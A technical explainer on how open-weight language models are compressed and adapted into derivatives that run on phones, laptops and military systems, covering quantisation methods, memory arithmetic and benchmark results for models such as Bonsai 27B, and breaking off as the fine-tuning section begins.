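# Shrinking and specialising open language models: how derivatives reach consumer devices and armed forces

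## What a released model is and how a derivative is made from it

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so that other people can download it, alter it and publish the altered version. A typical example is Qwen3.6-27B, a model of 27 billion such numbers that the Chinese company Alibaba put on two public download sites in April 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes how PrismML, a company that came out of a team of Caltech researchers, compressed the model until it fitted into the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro, then put its own version online for anyone to develop further. PrismML needed no help from Alibaba and no permission beyond the licence.

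The phone version is a derivative of its base model, Qwen3.6-27B. Derivatives like this one allow models built for data centres to run on phones, laptops and military computers.

### Weights, tokens and the forward pass

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each piece of text, called a token, that could come next. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several, so a token is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands.

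The computation runs as follows. A program cuts the text into tokens and swaps each token for a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of fixed numbers and mixes information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" come out differently when "river" stands nearby. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the formula

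$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. One run through the layers is a forward pass, and an answer 500 tokens long takes about 500 of them.

The fixed numbers in the tables are called weights, or parameters. During training, a program runs the model over enormous amounts of text and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Ordinary use after training doesn't change the weights, so a finished model is a very large file. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can edit the weights to make a different one.

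### What the user receives

The model card of Qwen3.6-27B, the descriptive page that accompanies a download, lists "model weights and configuration files". The configuration files record the shape of the network and how to cut text into tokens. A large enough computer can run the model using the weights, the configuration files and one of several free programs. Mirai, a firm that makes a compressed version for Apple computers but does not sell access to the original, reprints the Qwen card beneath its own.

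Releases usually leave out the training text and the training code, which is why "open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model or study how it was made. The research families OLMo and Pythia meet this standard, but most well-known models do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it asks for. Some companies use the terms loosely. Alibaba calls Qwen3.6-27B "fully open-source", whereas its competitor Moonshot AI calls its Kimi K3 model "open weight", a choice Willison (2026) approved of.

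A weights file is partly like a compiled program, the machine-readable version of software that comes without its source code. Nobody can read 27 billion weights as a programmer reads source code, or rebuild the model from scratch without the training data. But weights are easier to modify than a compiled program, because anyone with suitable hardware can resume training where the developer stopped.

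The companies behind Claude and GPT, by contrast, keep the weights private. Users send text to a company's servers and get text back, through an app or an API (an interface for other programs). The company can log that text, raise the price, alter the model overnight or withdraw it. Some developers offer the same model both ways. Alibaba, for example, gives away the weights of Qwen3.6-27B and also sells access to the model on its own cloud.

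### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Whether a device can run a model depends first on how many weights the model has in total and how many are active, meaning used for each token. A dense model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, uses every weight in every forward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 256 experts; the router selects eight per token, and one further expert always runs. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a directory entry that draws on Amazon's model card, lists 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones.

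Total parameters determine memory, because the router may call on any expert at the next token and all of them have to be at hand. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight:

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx 2 \times \text{total parameters}$$

The weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 gigabytes, and those of Ergo take up 2.2 terabytes. The computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each.

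Alibaba's earlier flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, shows the trade-off. It has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. It needs almost fifteen times as much memory as the dense 27-billion model but does about a third less arithmetic for each token. An operator with racks of memory and thousands of simultaneous users may well prefer it, but it is too large for a laptop. In Alibaba Cloud's own tests, the smaller model is also slightly better at programming, scoring 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, so laptop users give up less than the difference in size suggests.

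### Five ways to make a new model from an old one

Quantisation takes in a finished model and gives out the same network with fewer bits for each weight; this is what PrismML did. Fine-tuning takes in a model and a chosen set of examples, and gives out changed weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights to load alongside the unchanged originals. Developers do this to their own models too: according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company's current flagship is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Merging takes in two or more models with the same architecture, normally fine-tunes of one base, and gives out a single model. In the simplest version the new weights are a weighted average of the old ones,

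$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B ,$$

with no training at all. Format conversion takes in weights laid out for one program and gives out a file that another program can load. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF* is such a file, in the GGUF format that llama.cpp and similar programs for home computers use. Distillation takes in a teacher model's answers to a large number of prompts and gives out a student model whose training has pulled its own answers towards them.

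People often combine these steps, fine-tuning a model first and then quantising and converting it. Much of this work happens outside the big companies. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for publishing models, describes individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and redistribute base models, and so determine much of what ordinary users can run.

Quantising, fine-tuning, merging and converting all begin with the base model's weights, so the numbers in the new file correspond to numbers in the old one, and someone with both files can look for the resemblance. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be a closed model whose answers are bought through an API. The student can have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary. If it starts from random numbers or from another company's model, it shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing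 weights cannot reveal which model was the teacher. Strictly speaking, a student is a derivative of whatever model its training started from, not of its teacher. This report includes distillation because it moves a large model's abilities into a small one that fits on a device.

Sources also differ on what they count as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses which open models, counts fine-tunes and adapters but leaves out GGUF files and similar repackaged copies, which would otherwise dominate the figures for small, popular models. Here, "derivative" includes those copies too.

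### Why a phone owner and an army want the same thing

A model on the user's own machine works without a network. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Running the model locally also keeps data private, since nothing has to leave the device, and costs nothing per query. The lack of a per-query charge matters more as people give models longer tasks. An AI agent may call the model hundreds of times on one task, and PrismML argues that cloud charges then rise with every step while private files repeatedly cross the network. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) in July that customers were shifting towards cheaper open models. The same article reports that Uber had spent its AI budget for the year in four months.

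The owner of a downloaded model pays no charge per query but does pay for hardware and electricity. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the obstacle they named most often was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27%. Running a model saves money for someone whose phone or laptop is already paid for, but the saving is much less certain for a firm that has to buy servers to run a trillion-parameter model.

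Open weights also give users control over the model. Amazon (2026) says customers asked for them because they want to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. No supplier can retire or quietly replace a local copy, so it keeps behaving the same way.

Each of these has a military counterpart. A vehicle under radio jamming has no network either. Classified computers are often air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), so a model has to arrive as a file and stay there. An armed force that relies on a company's servers depends on the company, and the government it answers to, continuing to allow access. Mistral, the French developer, uses this independence as a selling point, promising institutions the power to "own, customize, and control" its models. Its launch page for Mistral Large 4 carries an endorsement from Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, which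 says it can tailor the model to its "mission needs". A testimonial on a vendor's page is weak evidence of military use, but it shows what the vendor thinks such buyers want to hear.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A weights file has no connection to the company that made it, which makes a local model dependable for its owner but leaves its developer with no control over it. Amazon could delete Ergo from every site it controls, and each copy already on someone else's disk would run as before. If a serious flaw is found later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licences don't change this much. Lambert points out that Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely, but while this may matter to a business with a registered address, it can hardly matter to an anonymous user with an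 offline laptop.

Developers therefore have to address safety before they publish a model. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Mistral first offered Large 4 through its own servers and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing the weights, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Such tests can only measure what people know how to get out of the model at the time. Better fine-tuning methods may be developed later, and these will also work on the weights already released.

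According to Hugging Face, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. But the model file stays the same after people stop using it, and someone with a harmful purpose does not need the newest model if an old one is good enough.

### From the Llama leak to the end of 2026

Within three weeks of the first Llama's announcement, people outside Meta had quantised it, fine-tuned it and distilled another model into it. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the full set on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly between their own machines. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest Llama, with 7 billion weights, on an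 ordinary MacBook by storing each weight in about four bits. Three days later a group at Stanford released Alpaca, the same small Llama fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model.

Meta then changed course and in July 2023 offered Llama 2 for general download. Lambert and Brand divide what followed into three periods, in each of which one region supplied more than half of both downloads and new fine-tunes. Europe led first, entirely because of two models from Mistral. American models took the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024. Chinese models took it after DeepSeek released V3 and R1 around the turn of 2025 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Their cumulative downloads passed the American total that summer. Hugging Face credits R1's sudden fame with leading other Chinese firms to release open models. Baidu, for example, went from no models on the site in 2024 to more than a hundred in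 2025.

Kimi from Moonshot and GLM from Zhipu have since joined Qwen and DeepSeek among the main Chinese families. The American families include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Meta's Muse and, since this month, Amazon's Ergo. The three big releases of late 2026 are all mixtures of experts. The table compares them with the model that PrismML compressed. The parameter counts for Mistral Large 4 come from Franzen, and those for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

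| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits per weight (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | April 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | late October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 2 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 5.6 TB |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 2.2 TB |

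The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open-weight models' scores on one broad index of ability on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had equally good closed models earlier, before releasing them.

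All three are far too large for a phone. Even the smallest of Amazon's official downloads of Ergo, which is already quantised, is 626 gigabytes. Far smaller models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, which run to March 2026, though automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same small file inflate that share.

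## Quantisation: fitting a model into a laptop or phone

Quantisation saves memory in proportion to the bits it removes from each weight. A model with $N$ weights, stored at an average of $b$ bits each, takes up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes.}$$

A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is far too large for a gaming graphics card. At 4.5 bits it takes up about 15.2 GB and fits on a good gaming card, and at 1.125 bits it takes up about 3.8 GB and fits on an expensive phone.

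The device also needs room for the text that the model is working on. When a model processes a token, it compares the token with every earlier one, using two lists of numbers (a key and a value) that it computed when it first read the earlier token. Programs keep these lists in memory, since recomputing them at every step would be very slow. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is

$$C = 2 \times L \times d \times \beta \times T,$$

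where $L$ is the number of layers that keep a cache, $d$ the length of each list, $\beta$ the bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens. The model card PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* gives measured memory use at several text lengths, and the differences between them work out at about 65 kilobytes per token for Qwen3.6-27B. At the model's maximum of 262,000 tokens, the cache would take some 17 GB, more than the weights themselves at 4.5 bits.

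This model's cache is relatively small because only 16 of its 64 layers keep one that grows, while the others keep a summary of fixed size. The cache can also be quantised to four bits per number, which shrinks it from 17 GB to 4.3 GB. The running program needs roughly another 1.3 GB for intermediate results.

### Rounding four weights by hand

The simplest way to store a weight in four bits is to turn it into a whole number between −7 and 7 and keep one shared multiplier, the scale, for a group of weights. The scale $s$ is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. Each weight $w$ becomes the integer $q = \text{round}(w/s)$, and the program restores the weight as $s \times q$ when needed.

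Take the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07. The scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.0714.

| Weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

No rounding error can exceed half the scale, here 0.036. If a fifth weight of 3.50 joins the group, the scale rises to 0.5, so 0.12 and 0.07 both become zero and 0.31 becomes 0.5. Of the original four weights, only −0.50 keeps its value, because it happens to be a multiple of the new scale.

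A table in a language model holds millions of weights, and a few of them are nearly always outliers. Programs therefore split each table into small groups, typically of 32 to 128 weights, and give each group its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. The scales also take up space. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why a "4-bit" format can take up 4.5 bits per weight. If 128 weights share the scale, it adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

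This method, called round-to-nearest, needs no text and no training, and an ordinary computer can apply it in minutes. It works well at eight bits, but at four and below the errors are large enough to make more careful methods worthwhile.

### GPTQ and AWQ: rounding with the inputs in mind

Round-to-nearest keeps every weight as close as possible to its old value, but what matters to a user is the output. GPTQ, a widely used method, looks for the rounded table $\widehat{W}$ that changes a layer's output least:

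$$\min_{\widehat{W}} \ \lVert W X - \widehat{W} X \rVert^2 ,$$

where $W$ is the original table and $X$ holds the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads some sample text. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, a Microsoft paper on two-bit models, set out the procedure. GPTQ rounds one column of the table, works out the error this causes, and adjusts all the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate. Then it moves to the next column. The size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the inputs vary together.

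Suppose two inputs always carry the same value and each has a weight of 0.12, with the scale as before. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.143, so together they contribute 0.286 instead of 0.24. GPTQ also rounds the first weight up to 0.143, but it then lowers the second to 0.097 before rounding it to 0.071. The total is now 0.214, so the error falls from 0.046 to 0.026, even though the second weight is further from its true value.

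GPTQ needs only a little text. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) used 128 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 65,000 tokens. The method requires no training, and because it works through the layers in order, a single graphics card can quantise a model larger than its memory.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) reduces rounding errors in the weights that multiply unusually large inputs, because those errors do more damage. It runs sample text through the model to find these inputs, multiplies the corresponding weights by some factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor so that the unrounded result would not change. If AWQ doubles the 0.12 in the example to 0.24, the stored integer becomes 3, which restores to 0.214, or 0.107 after halving. The error drops from 0.023 to 0.013. This works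 as long as the enlarged weight doesn't become the biggest in its group, since that would raise the scale for all the others. AWQ therefore tries several factors for each layer. Its requirements are about as modest as GPTQ's.

### GGUF files and llama.cpp's k-quants

Most people who run models at home use neither method directly, but download a GGUF file that someone else has quantised. GGUF is a file format, not a quantisation method. A single file holds the weights, the vocabulary and a description of the network, which is all llama.cpp needs to run the model. The file records the number format of each table of weights separately, so different tables can have different precisions.

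The common formats in these files are llama.cpp's k-quants. The four-bit one divides weights into blocks of 256, each made up of eight groups of 32. Every group has a scale and an offset (a number added after scaling, for groups whose weights are not centred on zero), and these are themselves quantised to six bits. Two 16-bit numbers per block set their range. The total is

$$4 + \frac{8 \times (6+6) + 2 \times 16}{256} = 4.5 \ \text{bits per weight.}$$

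A file labelled Q4_K_M stores most tables in this four-bit format and some of the more sensitive ones in six bits. Unsloth takes this further by estimating the importance of each layer and storing the less important ones in very few bits, according to the bibliography of *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026). Making such files requires no training and, at most, some sample text.

The labels on these files are therefore a poor guide to size. Sukthanker and Cameron measured the "2-bit" Q2_K file of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at 3.62 bits per parameter, and the Q4_K_M file at 5.15. They tested both on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The original model solved 91.2% of the problems and Q4_K_M solved 90.8%, so four-bit compression barely reduced accuracy. A Q3_K_M file solved 84.3%, and Q2_K only 41.9%. The smallest file they tried, at 2.82 bits per parameter, solved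 1%.

### MXFP4: a four-bit format for chips

In the formats above, the permitted values are evenly spaced. MXFP4, an industry standard, spaces them more closely near zero, where most weights lie. Each four-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, so the format uses 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two.

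For the four weights in the example, the scale is 0.125, and they come back as 0.125, −0.50, 0.25 and 0.0625. The 0.12 is now much more accurate than before (an error of 0.005), while the 0.31 is much less accurate (an error of 0.06). The main attraction of MXFP4 is that recent data-centre and gaming chips can multiply numbers in this format directly, without first unpacking them. Plain conversion to MXFP4 needs no data, but a developer can also train a model for the format, as OpenAI did before it released most of gpt-oss's weights in MXFP4.

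### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Below about three bits per weight, even careful rounding damages the model too much, and the remedy is to resume training with a method called quantisation-aware training. A program rounds the weights, runs text through the rounded network and compares its next-token probabilities with those of the original. It then has to work out which way to change each weight, but a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the standard calculation gives no direction. The program therefore calculates the change as if the weights had not been rounded, and applies it to a high-precision copy of each weight. Small changes accumulate in the copy until it passes the midpoint between two permitted values, and the rounded weight then switches from one to the other.

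Surprisingly few of the stored integers have to change. In a long run of such training on Qwen3-1.7B, Sukthanker and Cameron saw 6.4% of them change. They also kept all the integers fixed and retrained only the scales and a few other high-precision numbers, which together make up less than 1% of the model. That brought its MATH-500 score back up from 14.8 to 47.5.

The method needs a lot of data and hardware. The main training stage in *ThinkBit* used 537 million tokens, about eight thousand times what Wang and Bagci gave GPTQ, and the best results took up to 2.1 billion. With a standard training method, the hidden copy, the proposed changes and their running averages take about 16 bytes per weight, or some 430 GB for a model with 27 billion weights. Making a model that runs on a phone therefore requires a server. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal,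 Makin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers at Meta, recommends the method where accuracy matters and the resources for retraining exist. People who only want to specialise a model can leave the quantised weights unchanged and train a small adapter on top.

### Why memory speed limits generation speed

Fewer bits also make a model faster. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every active weight from memory, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. Hence a ceiling:

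$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}} .$$

Generating each token with a dense model requires reading the whole file plus the key-value cache. A mixture-of-experts model requires reading only the active weights, so a large one can run quickly on a machine with enough memory to hold all of it.

On Apple's M4 Pro laptop chip, PrismML's two compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B run well below the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. Apple rates that bandwidth at 273 GB per second, so the 7.17 GB version can generate at most 38 tokens per second, and PrismML measured 18. The 3.8 GB version can generate at most about 72, and PrismML measured 26. Nearly halving the file size made the model only 1.4 times as fast. Unpacking such heavily compressed weights also takes time. On the newer M5 Pro, the smaller version was 1.7 times as fast as the larger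 one.

The smaller version of a model is also faster on the iPhone 17 Pro Max. An 8-billion-parameter model generates 44 tokens per second at about one bit per weight and 14 at four bits, according to PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*. But PrismML's two 27-billion-parameter versions run at almost the same speed (98 and 105 tokens per second) on an H100, a data-centre card with more than ten times the M4 Pro's memory bandwidth, because launching each small calculation takes longer than fetching the weights.

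Speculative decoding is one way around the ceiling. A small helper model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Output quality doesn't drop, because the large model rejects drafted tokens that don't match its own predictions. PrismML measured a speed gain of about a third on the H100 but leaves the helper off by default on Apple machines, where it isn't worthwhile. In *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer reported that speed fell from 43 to 29 tokens per second with the helper on, though the software build was also throwing errors.

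### Bonsai 27B

PrismML released Bonsai 27B in July 2026 in two versions. In the binary version, each weight is either $+s$ or $-s$, where $s$ is a 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights. The sign takes one bit and each weight's share of the scale adds 0.125 bits, for a total of 1.125 bits per weight. In the ternary version, a weight can also be zero. Each weight then carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of information, or about 1.71 bits with its share of the scale.

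The binary version's file takes up 3.9 GB. The ternary version's 5.9 GB is a theoretical size, because current software stores each three-valued weight in two bits, which leaves one of the four possible codes unused. The llama.cpp download is therefore about 7.2 GB, and the version for Apple's MLX software is 8.49 GB, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks and compared them with ordinary GGUF files of the same model.

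| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | True bits per weight | Size | Average score | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 | 100% |
| Q4_K_XL ("4-bit") | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 | 99.9% |
| IQ2_XXS ("2-bit") | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 | 85.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB (7.2 GB as shipped) | 80.49 | 94.6% |
| Binary Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.11 | 89.5% |

Beating a conventional file with less than half the memory is impressive, but "89.5% retained" understates the loss a user would notice. The detailed scores are in PrismML's card for the binary version, which thoddnn reposted in *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*. On τ²-Bench, which tests whether a model can serve a customer by using software tools over many steps, the score fell from 82.9 to 61.3, so the model now fails 39% of the tasks instead of 17%. On a test of questions about images, it fell from 79.9 to 60.5. The mathematics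 average, which PrismML calls nearly untouched, includes two tests that can't show much damage because the original scored above 95 on them.

PrismML has not published how it trained the models or what data it used, as Sukthanker and Cameron point out, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the binary version produces about 11 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 15 minutes and, at PrismML's figure of 672 tokens per percentage point of charge, use about 15% of the battery. The phone also slows down slightly as it heats up. It processes input much faster, at 111 tokens per second, but a 10,000-token document still takes a minute and a half to process before the answer begins.

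Memory is also tight. PrismML puts the amount available to one app on a 12 GB iPhone at about 6 GB, and the binary weights take up 4.2 GB in Apple's format. By a rough calculation, after allowing for working space, the rest can hold about 25,000 tokens of text with a four-bit cache, compared with the 262,000 that the model can handle on a larger machine.

### Tests by outsiders

Sukthanker and Cameron tested PrismML's earlier and smaller Bonsai models, and the results are much less favourable. The table shows their scores for versions of Qwen3-8B. The short tests column gives the average score across seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils.

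| Version of Qwen3-8B | Size | Short tests | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.4 GB | 70.7 | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 3.28 GB | 67.2 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 2.18 GB | 66.5 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| ThinkBit | 2.08 GB | 65.8 | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| Binary Bonsai | 1.16 GB | 62.0 | 71.8 | 12.6 |

On the short tests, binary Bonsai keeps 88% of the original's performance, close to what PrismML reports for the 27-billion version, but on AIME it keeps less than a fifth. These results may not carry over to Bonsai 27B, because Sukthanker and Cameron are promoting a rival method and larger models lose less from compression. Their own two-bit compression lowered MATH-500 scores by 18 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by under three points at 14 billion. PrismML's own AIME results for binary Bonsai 27B, 87 to 89 against 93 for the original, may well be right, but they still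 need a similar check.

So far the outside tests of the 27-billion-parameter version are informal. On the NVIDIA forum, one user ran both the binary and ternary versions on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory and compared them with Gemma 4 12B, a smaller Google model trained for four-bit use. Gemma was faster, and the user judged it clearly better. The same user found the binary version long-winded but decent and the ternary one confidently wrong, the reverse of PrismML's ranking. These are one person's impressions, but the comparison a buyer should care about is with a smaller four-bit model that would fit in the same space. PrismML's model cards omit that comparison and instead compare Bonsai with compressed versions of models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

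*ThinkBit* provides some evidence that the largest model that can be compressed to fit the available memory is not always the best choice. Its best two-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B takes 0.52 GB and scores 73.0 on MATH-500. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B at eight bits takes 0.64 GB and scores 76.0, although it does worse on everything else that Sukthanker and Cameron tested.

### What low precision damages first

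Wang and Bagci tested whether compression removes abilities in a predictable order. They damaged eight models in seven ways, some using random noise and others using real compression methods, and tested each on 16 short-answer tasks. Each model failed the tasks in nearly the same order however it was damaged. Tasks failed early if the intact model had scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. Models lost facts early if the answers were rare in training text, so a compressed model can still name famous capitals when it can no longer name obscure ones.

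Damaged models also struggled to follow strict formats. When one had to write its answer twice, separated by a comma, most of its errors were formatting errors, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. This matters for agents because a tool call with a missing bracket fails even if the model chose the right tool. Developers can prevent some of these errors with software that forces valid output.

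The pattern did not hold for long answers, such as multi-step reasoning and code, and under GPTQ the order differed from one model to another. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that small errors build up over a long reasoning trace. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of introducing a mistake the model never recovered from, a 10,000-token trace would fail 63% of the time. Often the model never stops generating. Sukthanker and Cameron found that the original Qwen3-1.7B finished 99% of its reasoning traces, while the two-bit GGUF versions finished about half.

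Short tests can miss the damage from heavy compression. PrismML reports that a competitor's "2-bit" IQ2_XXS version of Qwen3.6-27B still scores 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, but only 57.5 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics exam. Bonsai keeps nearly all its mathematical ability but loses more in knowledge, instruction following and tool use. Retraining probably accounts for the difference. The abilities a heavily compressed model keeps seem to depend a good deal on the data used to retrain it. When Sukthanker and Cameron added complete reasoning traces to their training data, their smallest model's MATH-500 score rose by 26 points at the same file size.

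Tool use appears to break down below a certain precision. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three small models at six precisions on tasks that paired Polish requests with English tool descriptions. All three collapsed between three and two bits, but they failed differently.

Even four-bit quantisation can make a model worse in less common languages. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), Qwen 3.5 4B lost 8% on questions originally written in Yoruba and 1% on those in Swahili, while losses in Japanese were negligible. One user of PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf* complained that the ternary version's Russian is badly damaged and that it keeps switching to English.

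Very small models have the least capacity to lose when quantised. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes converting a 0.8-billion-parameter model to ternary weights with 72 million tokens of retraining. The converted model answered "A" to 98.6% of multiple-choice questions, so its score on the usual test mostly reflected how often A was correct. The paper concludes that such a model can't replace the original for general use but may still be a good base for retraining on one narrow task.

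Users can't easily notice this damage. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models still answer fluently and that their confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy. The loss shows only when a model is tested on questions with known answers. Compression can also alter refusals and other safety behaviour, and those changes are also hard to notice without testing.

### What consumer devices can run in late 2026

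A phone with 12 GB of memory can run a 27-billion-parameter model at one bit per weight or an 8-billion-parameter model at four bits, but most phones have less memory. Maliakkal and colleagues suggest models of about 7 billion parameters for phones with 4 to 8 GB, and under 3 billion for cheaper phones.

Ternary Bonsai fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It needs 8.4 GB with a short text and 14.7 GB with a text of 100,000 tokens, though compressing the cache reduces the latter to about 10 GB. PrismML considers an ordinary four-bit version too large for most laptops. That version needs about 19 GB with a short text, so it fits on a laptop with 32 GB, and by PrismML's own figures it is almost as good as the original model.

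NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of fast memory, is the strongest common option. It can run the four-bit version with a 100,000-token text, using 25.6 GB. It also runs the two Bonsai versions at 134 and 163 tokens per second, twelve to fifteen times the speed of binary Bonsai on the iPhone.

The lag behind the best models is harder to estimate. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that models running on a single card of this kind matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old.

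Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is similar, but no consumer device can hold Kimi. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. None of these estimates covers phones, where the lag must be longer than on a gaming card, because Binary Bonsai scores nine points below the four-bit version of the same model, which the card can run.

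## Fine-tuning: changing what a model knows and does

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, unlike quantisation, which is meant to preserve it. The developer resumes training on a small set of chosen examples, often a few thousand. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants.

### One training step

Suppose the wanted answer is three tokens long. A program runs the question and answer through the model in one forward pass and reads off the probability of each correct token, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms,

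$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the answer's token number $t$, and $T$ the answer's length. Here the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.34. If every correct token had a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The question's own tokens don't count towards the loss, since the developer wants a model that answers such questions and has no need of one that writes them.

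The program then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program averages the gradient over a batch of examples and uses an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight and usually moves it by no more than about $\eta$ per step. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tuned nine models on data from four business customers and found that a rate near 0.00003 worked best when they trained every weight. One pass through their 5,000 examples, 16 at a time, takes 313 steps, so a weight would move by only about 0.01 even if every step pushed it the same way.

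### What full fine-tuning costs in memory

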